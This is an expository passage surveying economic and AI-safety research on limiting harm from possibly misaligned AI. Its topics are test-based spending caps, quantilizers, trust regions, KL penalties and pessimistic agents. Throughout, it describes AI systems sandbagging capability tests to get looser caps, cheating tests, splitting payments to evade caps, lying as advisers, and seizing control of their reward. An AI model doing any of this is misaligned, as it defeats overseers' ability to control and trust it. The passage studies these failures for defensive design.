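| | Bias of the weaker AI | Bias of the stronger AI | Best cap for the weaker | Best cap for the stronger | Loss with one cap for both | Lowest loss with a test | Loss if the developer knew the type |
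|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI is less biased | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Stronger AI is more biased | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.042 |

*Average losses when the developer can set only caps.*

When the stronger AI is less biased, it has no reason to sandbag the test, because a low score would bring a tighter cap. The weaker AI would like the looser cap but can't pass the test. The developer does as well as if it knew the AI's type.

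When the stronger AI is more biased, the developer's best cap for it is the lower one, so the AI deliberately fails the test to get the higher cap of 0.8. The average loss is then 0.049, slightly worse than without testing. The developer can do no better than a single cap of about 0.71, which is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of AIs. An AI will reveal its ability only if a higher score never brings a lower cap.

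If bias first rises with ability and then falls, tests are useful for part of the ability range. The developer sets one cap for a group of AIs with mid-range ability and a looser cap for AIs whose test scores prove they are more capable than that group.

A cap should also never exceed what the AI has shown it can do. In the second case, a bias of 0.1 alone would justify a cap of 0.9 for the weaker AI, but that AI can't spend more than 0.8. The extra 0.1 would benefit only a stronger AI that had sandbagged, and would raise the average loss to about 0.056.

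The second case looks uncomfortably like current safety policies, in which restrictions tighten as measured capability rises. An AI can end up sandbagging without understanding this. If developers retrain models whose misconduct they detect and keep the rest, they may select for models that misbehave only when nobody can tell. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general scores, and others in which hidden abilities tended to stay hidden despite attempts to bring them out.

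The developer may be able to avoid this problem, because the second result assumes that the developer can adjust only the cap, while the general model also allows a reward for the test result itself. If the AI's loss is measured in the same way as the developer's, the stronger AI loses just under 0.1 when its cap falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A reward of 0.1 for passing the harder test would therefore make honesty worthwhile, and the weaker AI couldn't collect it. The developer would then do as well as if it knew the AI's type. This calculation is this report's own, based on the model's assumptions, and it holds only if the AI values the reward enough, which was also the doubtful part of the scaled reward.

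The assumption that abilities can't be faked is also questionable, since models do exploit flawed coding tests. In the first case, a weaker AI that got the cap of 0.9 by cheating would spend up to its limit of 0.8, and the loss from that AI would rise from 0.075 to 0.088. So a developer who loosens permissions after a high score should worry mainly about cheating, and one who tightens them should worry about sandbagging.

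Sandbagging is also harder for an AI that can't tell a test from a real task. Bergemann and colleagues cite *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024), in which Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen consider using this uncertainty to discipline AIs and screen out misaligned ones. For example, if an AI gains 3 points by misbehaving on a real task and loses 10 by misbehaving in a test, it should behave whenever it thinks the probability of a test is above about 23%. But leading models can already tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance.

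All these losses are averages, so they depend on how likely the developer thinks each kind of AI is. A developer can guarantee a limit on the expected loss without these probabilities. If no AI has a bias above 0.4, a cap of 0.6 keeps the expected loss to at most about 0.075 for every AI able to spend at least 0.6. Tying caps to test scores can lower the average loss here, but it can't lower this worst-case limit if one of the AIs might have a bias of 0.4.

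### When the bias is unknown

A developer may be sure that an AI is highly capable and unsure only how its goals are biased. Capability tests don't help then, because any AI can claim any bias. Bergemann and colleagues show that a single cap does at least as well as any menu of permissions, provided the biases aren't too large.

The cap also reduces the extra loss from not knowing the AI's bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.35, instead of certain to be 0.25, the expected loss without a cap rises from 0.0625 to 0.0725. With the best cap, which is now about 0.73, it rises only from 0.042 to 0.044, because the cap restrains the AI more when its bias is larger.

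A developer could also let a second, weaker AI set the rules. In another example, a monitor can see the stronger AI's bias but not the right action, and it chooses from a set of reward schedules that each cancel a particular bias. The monitor may also be biased and choose the wrong schedule to get the action it prefers. To deter this, every schedule includes an extreme action that tempts the stronger AI only when the schedule doesn't match its bias. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 that understated the stronger AI's bias by 0.1 would gain about 0.009 on average but lose about 0.055, because one time in ten the stronger AI would take an extreme action, such as spending 1.8.

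The human gets the right action every time and needs to know only a limit on the monitor's bias. But the scheme punishes honest mistakes as well as lies. If the monitor misjudged the bias by 0.1 in good faith, the human's expected loss would be about 0.081, more than the loss from an AI with a bias of 0.25 and no cap. The scheme also makes extreme actions available by design, which seems unwise if nobody is sure how much damage they could do.

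### An action the designer never listed

All these results about tests and caps assume a complete list of actions. Bergemann and colleagues leave relaxing that assumption to future work, but they mention a related paper, Gan and Li's *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026). In it, only the agent knows which options are feasible, and it can prove that some of them are, but the principal chooses the action. This model fits an AI that only proposes plans better than one that carries them out.

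The added-action test shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the AI with a bias of 0.25 has a cap of 0.75 that applies to each payment. If the AI finds it can split a purchase into two payments, it can again overspend by 0.25 on every job, and the expected loss goes back to 1/16. An action that let it change the cap, or do something other than spend money, could be far worse.

The revelation principle doesn't help here, because the designer sets rewards only for actions listed in the model. If the software that enforces permissions uses a list of forbidden actions, it lets an action missing from the model through as though its reward were zero. If it uses a list of allowed actions, it blocks the action, provided it can recognise the action as new. A split payment would probably get through either way, since each half looks like an ordinary permitted payment.

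A limit on total spending, like those *Proof-Carrying Contracts* enforces, would catch the split. A developer could therefore use tests to set the size of the limit and proofs to enforce it, but someone would still have to know to limit spending.

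## Bound the AI's influence whatever it chooses

A split payment gets around a spending cap because the cap applies to only one kind of action. A designer can instead limit how much any of the AI's choices can affect the outcome. If the AI only gives advice, the designer can restrict what it knows or how far people follow it. If the AI acts for itself, the usual approach is to tie its behaviour to what a trusted person would do.

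### Limit what the AI can tell apart

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a designer who must decide which patients get a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Past records show what share of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. The designer gives an AI one more attribute of each patient, and the AI reports how that attribute relates to need. The designer then treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment.

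The AI knows the truth. An aligned AI reports it, while a hostile AI tells the most harmful lie that is consistent with the records.

Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the attribute splits patients into a group of 40% and a group of 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI says so, which gives an average payoff of 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, with the same facts, the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie fits the records. The designer then treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and the payoff is −0.6. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and get 0.

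A different attribute can make the AI much less dangerous. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment, and the attribute separates only 1% of patients from the other 99%. A hostile AI can still get the 1% treated. To get the 99% treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, but that would be 49.5% of all patients, which is inconsistent with the records. So the AI can cause at most 1% of patients to be mistreated, whatever it reports. It can also do little good, since the best-case payoff is now 0.01.

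Fudenberg and Liang call the set of best trade-offs between the two cases the efficient frontier. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the frontier is a straight line. An attribute that isolates a share *q* of patients, where *q* is no larger than the share who need treatment, gives a best case of *q* and a worst case of −*q*. The possible loss equals the possible gain, so a designer who thinks the AI is more likely hostile than aligned should tell it nothing.

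When between a third and two thirds of patients need treatment, the AI has more room to lie, and the frontier bends. These are its corners when 40% need treatment:

| Share of patients the attribute isolates | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of a hostile AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |

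Up to 20%, the AI can't get the larger group treated, because half of that group would be more than 40% of all patients. Above 20% it can, so increasing the possible gain by a second 0.2 increases the possible loss by 0.4.

In a revised version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) remove this extra danger by letting the designer also fix the share of patients treated. The AI then chooses only which patients fill this quota. With a quota of 40%, the worst case in the example improves from −0.6 to −0.4. But with a quota alone, each unit of possible gain comes with at least one unit of possible loss.

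To get a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss, the designer has to restrict what the AI's data can reveal. Suppose 4/9 of patients need treatment, and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. If the data is unrestricted, the designer should ignore the AI. Suppose instead that the designer treats one patient in six and supplies only data that can't single out a group in which fewer than a third need treatment. An aligned AI can still find patients who all need treatment, for a payoff of 1/6. A hostile AI has to pick a group in which at least a third need treatment, so the worst payoff is −1/18, and the possible gain is three times the possible loss.

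The restriction lets the AI identify patients who will clearly benefit from treatment, but not those whom treatment will clearly harm. If most patients need treatment, the reverse holds. The restriction protects the designer most when close to half of patients need treatment. If only one in ten does, no restriction on the data can ensure that more than a tenth of those treated will benefit. A designer who grows more worried about the AI should therefore stop using it first for the groups in which the share of patients needing treatment is furthest from half.

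The designer doesn't have to list the lies an AI might tell, because the limits hold for all of them. But the designer has to be right about what the data can reveal. Fudenberg and Liang let the designer choose this assumption freely and leave deriving such limits from real data to later work. A capable AI may find a pattern in medical images that no doctor knew about, which would break the limit of one third without any new action.

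The limits also assume that the AI can only report or fill the quota. If the AI in the 1% example could also edit the past records, it could get everyone treated. The payoff would then be 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.5, instead of −0.01.

### Limit how far advice can move a decision

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, take the AI's information as given and ask how far a person should follow its advice. The AI reports a belief. The report is honest with a known probability and could otherwise be anything, so the person plans for the most harmful possibility. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule can always be described by a trust region. The person accepts any report inside the region and replaces any report outside it with the nearest one inside, where "nearest" depends on the decision's stakes.

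In their main example, a doctor decides whether a patient needs more tests. The patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, a correct decision is worth 1, and the doctor and the AI have separate evidence of equal quality. If the AI is honest with 75% probability, the trust region runs from about 36% to 64%, so the doctor treats a reported 99% chance of illness as if it were 64%. Suppose the doctor's own evidence puts the chance at 20%. Combining that with the reported 99% would give 96%, and the doctor would order tests, but combining it with 64% gives only 31%, so the doctor doesn't order them.

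The limit of 64% is the weighted average of what honest and hostile AIs actually believe the chance of illness to be when they send a report above 64%. If the hostile AI uses the most harmful strategy, such a report comes from an honest AI about 68% of the time, and the honest AI's estimate then averages 82%. The other 32% of the time, it comes from a hostile AI whose true estimate averages 25%.

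| How the doctor uses the AI | Honest AI | Hostile AI | Average if the AI is honest with probability 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Takes every report at face value | 83.3% | 25% | 68.8% |
| Uses the trust region | 80.2% | 66.1% | 76.7% |

*Share of correct decisions, calculated from Dworczak and Smolin's model.*

Trusting the AI fully is worse than ignoring it, even though it is probably honest. The trust region is better than either, but it beats a doctor working alone by only 1.7 points. The estimate of the AI's honesty can be fairly wrong, since this region beats ignoring the AI as long as the probability that the AI is honest is above about 63%. Even a doctor who is 99% sure the AI is honest should cap its reports at about 92%.

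If the question has only two possible answers, an AI that is more likely hostile than honest is no help. With more possible answers, it can be. Suppose a machine has one of ten equally likely faults, and an AI that knows which one is honest only 20% of the time. Even if it lies the rest of the time, the fault it names is the right one 20% of the time, against 10% for a guess. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the level of honesty at which advice starts to help lies between 1/*N* and 1/2 for *N* possible states of the world, depending on what the AI can observe. (This assumes that any extra information would improve the decision. A person with only two options and no evidence of their own should either trust the AI completely or ignore it, and should always ignore it if it is less than 50% likely to be honest.)

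The weak point is the probability that the AI is honest, which nobody has a good way to measure. This probability also applies to the whole system, not to each report separately. If a hospital uses one AI for every patient and that AI turns out to be hostile, the share of correct decisions could fall to 66% for all patients at once. A trust region also works only if the person keeps the final decision, so it doesn't limit an AI that can order the tests itself.

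### Choose among things a trusted person might do

For an AI that acts, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as how often a careful employee would take each one. It ranks the actions by the designer's measure, then picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. With *q* = 1, it imitates the employee. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action the employee might take.

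MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's main result, that the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the inequality the proof depends on. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the employee takes action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer does.

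1. The quantilizer drops everything below the top fraction *q* and scales up what is left by 1/*q*. So *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action.
2. Let *h*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by it gives *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*)/*q*.
3. Adding this up over all actions gives E_Q[*h*] ≤ E_D[*h*]/*q*.

If the employee's expected harm is 0.001 and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1%. That is quite possible when the measure is flawed, because actions that exploit the flaw score well.

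The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful, or what the AI is able to do. The bound covers an action that nobody listed as long as the employee would rarely or never take it. Among methods that guarantee the bound, quantilizing gets the highest expected score. A method that takes any action more than 1/*q* times as often as the employee does can't guarantee it, because all the harm might lie in that one action.

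Lowering *q* soon improves the score too little to justify the added risk of harm. Suppose the employee's actions have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, for an average of 50. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% averages 95 and may do 10 times as much harm as the employee. Narrowing that to the top 1% raises the average only to 99.5 but raises the possible harm to 100 times the employee's.

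A similar bound holds for a much simpler procedure, in which the employee independently writes 100 plans and an AI picks one. The chosen plan can't do more harm than all 100 plans would do together, so its expected harm is at most 100 times the average for the employee's plans. This holds even if the AI deliberately picks the worst plan, but not if it can rewrite the plans or depart from the chosen plan while carrying it out.

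### Where the 1/*q* bound stops helping

The bound is a multiple of the employee's expected harm, so it is only as good as that figure. Suppose the employee has a one-in-a-million chance of taking an action that does a billion units of harm. The expected harm is 1,000, and with *q* = 0.01 the bound is 100,000. The AI could then take that action with a probability as high as one in 10,000. The designer probably wouldn't know about the problem, because a record of 10,000 of the employee's decisions would have only a 1% chance of including the action. One such action is handing the task to another AI that doesn't have these limits. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if it is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, but an employee in a hurry might do it occasionally.

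Repeated use is more dangerous when harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster needs three separate actions, and the employee takes each with probability 0.001. The employee then causes the disaster once in a billion attempts. An AI that quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.01 may take each action with probability 0.1, and so cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts, which is 100³, or a million, times as often as the employee. The designer can bring this factor back down to 100 by quantilizing complete plans, but this leaves little room for improvement at each step. For a plan of 100 steps, it allows about as much selection as dropping the worst 4.5% of options at every step.

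The harm function also has to be non-negative, which excludes unmeasured benefits. Suppose half the employee's actions do unmeasured good worth 10 and the other half do unmeasured harm of 10, so the average effect is zero. If the harmful half scores better, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 takes only harmful actions and does 10 in unmeasured harm on average. Carey proves that when unmeasured effects could be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

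Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed scores, using recordings of human play. AI systems trained to maximise the score exploited its flaws, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But plain imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two games, including pinball, the only one in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The pinball quantilizers had learned from 380 recordings, so they had samples of human play and not the true distribution. Training a quantilizer well may be hard in general. A proponent of a rival idea called it an open problem in a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

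### Staying close to an imitation

For most purposes, the trusted distribution will itself be an estimate, such as a model that has learned to predict what people do. The quantilizer's bound is then based on the expected harm of actions drawn from the model, not of the actions people would take. Suppose the model gives a disastrous action a probability of 0.001, but people would never take it. Their expected harm from that action is zero, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may take it with a probability of 0.1.

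Developers of language models commonly train a model on rewards while penalising it for moving away from a base model that has learned to predict text. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the new model's behaviour gives, on average, that it didn't come from the base model. By the same measure, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 moves at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, from its trusted distribution.

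Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this protects much less than it seems to when the base model imitates a person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action and the imitation gives it a probability of 0.001. The imitation is still very good by the usual standard. An AI that behaves exactly like the imitation has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the person, because the AI sometimes does something the person never would.

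Their main theorem concerns new situations. It assumes an ideal imitator that weighs every possible hypothesis about how the person behaves and favours simple ones. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the person. There is a variant that behaves identically until some new event happens, and from then on does whatever maximises the AI's reward.
2. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant takes only slightly longer to write down. With Δ extra bits, it starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight.
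3. Until the event happens, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data on the person's behaviour can separate them.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore still gives reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least 2^−Δ. An AI that switches to it moves at most Δ bits.

If Δ is 20, the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a million. A lifetime allowance of 20 bits averages only 0.01 bits per step over 2,000 steps, but the AI can behave exactly like the imitator until something new happens and then use the whole allowance at once. If maximising the reward means taking control of it, the AI can then do what the penalty was meant to prevent.

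More training data helps very little. It makes simple new events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions after training on enormous amounts of data.

The theorem shows that a harmful policy exists within the allowance, but not that training would find it. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence that it would by training an AI on rewards while keeping it close to the language model Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral rarely gave simple behaviours a very low probability, and the trained AI exploited this. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that the models of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

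Other measures of distance can be worse than the KL divergence. If the designer limits only how much probability the AI may move, a limit of 10% lets it take a disastrous action 10% of the time, even when the imitation is perfect. A limit on the KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the base model gives zero probability.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead. An ordinary imitator averages over its hypotheses. If three equally plausible hypotheses say that a person would take an action 2%, 1% and 0% of the time, it takes the action 1% of the time. Their cautious imitator uses the lowest figure for each action, here 0%, and asks the person for help the rest of the time. As long as the true hypothesis is among those it considers, it never takes an action more often than the person would. A quantilizer based on it would then do at most 1/*q* times as much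 harm as the person, provided that asking for help is harmless. But the ideal version takes far too much computation to run, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal.

### Assume the worst about anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an AI that pursues rewards and asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps a set of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step it selects the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 99%. It rates each plan by the lowest expected reward the plan has under any of these models, and prefers the plan with the highest rating. A mentor, who may be a human, takes over whenever every plan's rating is zero. The mentor also takes over at random, and more often when the AI thinks the mentor might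 do much better than its own cautious plan.

The guarantee concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, a sufficiently pessimistic AI will probably never be the one to cause it for the first time. The proof uses the same device as the argument about imitation, but here it works in the designer's favour:

1. Take the true model of the world, and make a variant that is identical until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever.
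2. As long as the event hasn't happened, the two fit the data equally well, so experience never rules the variant out.
3. If β is high enough, the variant stays among the models the AI considers. Any plan that causes the event at once then has a worst case of zero.
4. The AI therefore chooses another plan or hands over to the mentor.

The probability that the AI breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β)/(*c* · *w*),

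where *w* is the probability the AI gives the true model at the start, and *c* is how plausible the variant is compared with the true model. Suppose *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001. To keep the probability below 1%, 1 − β must be at most one in ten million. If the mentor chooses the actions for long enough at first to raise *w* to 0.5, five in a million is enough.

If the mentor would never cause a particular disaster, a pessimistic enough AI probably won't either. No one has to describe the disaster, recognise it when it happens, or list the actions that could cause it. Of the results here, this comes closest to what a designer with an incomplete list of actions needs.

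Cohen and Hutter also prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The AI can earn more than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the AI comes to favour the first.

However, the ideal version is impractical to compute except with very simple sets of models. The performance results hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that is. The AI's set of models must include the true one, and the models in it must be able to determine whether the event has happened. A mentor who causes a disaster once also removes the protection against a second one.

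The AI avoids good new events as readily as bad ones. An AI asked to find a cure would not try a new kind of drug until the mentor had tried it. In practice β must stay below 1, which limits the precedents the AI respects. Almost every action makes something happen for the first time, if only because nobody has done it on that date, so an AI that respected every precedent would never act without the mentor. With a fixed β, the AI protects less well against disasters that take longer to describe, because their variants of the true model start out less plausible.

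### What each method needs and gives up

| Method | What the designer has to know | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on information (Fudenberg and Liang) | Past success rates, the cost of a mistake and what the data can reveal | Gains from differences the AI can't see |
| Trust region (Dworczak and Smolin) | How likely the AI is to be honest, and how good its evidence is | Much of the value of advice that is confident and correct |
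| Quantilizer | A trusted distribution of actions with very little expected harm | The highest scores, and anything the trusted person would never do |
| Pessimistic AI (Cohen and Hutter) | A set of models that includes the truth, and a safe mentor | Practicality, the mentor's time and new events of every kind |

The economists' work of 2025 and 2026 makes the weakest assumptions about the AI. Information limits and trust regions work even if the AI is hostile and nobody understands it, because they apply to what people give it and what people do with its answers. Their main assumption is that the AI can affect the world only through those answers. This may be reasonable for an AI that analyses scans, but it is harder to believe of one that writes and runs software.

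Quantilizers and pessimistic AIs are designed to act in the world, but their guarantees hold only if the AI makes decisions in the specified way. The safeguard is therefore part of the system it is supposed to restrain. If a developer tries to train a quantilizer and gets an AI that chooses actions some other way, the bound does not apply.

Letting an AI choose among plans that people have written avoids both problems to some extent. The plans can involve real actions, and the bound holds whichever plan the AI picks. However, people must write all the plans and carry out the chosen one. With ten plans, whose scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 as before, an AI that picks the highest score would average about 91 instead of 50. Even a hostile AI could raise the expected harm to at most ten times that of a randomly chosen plan from the same writers. But the AI could never suggest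 anything its overseers hadn't thought of, and for many tasks such suggestions are the reason for using an AI.
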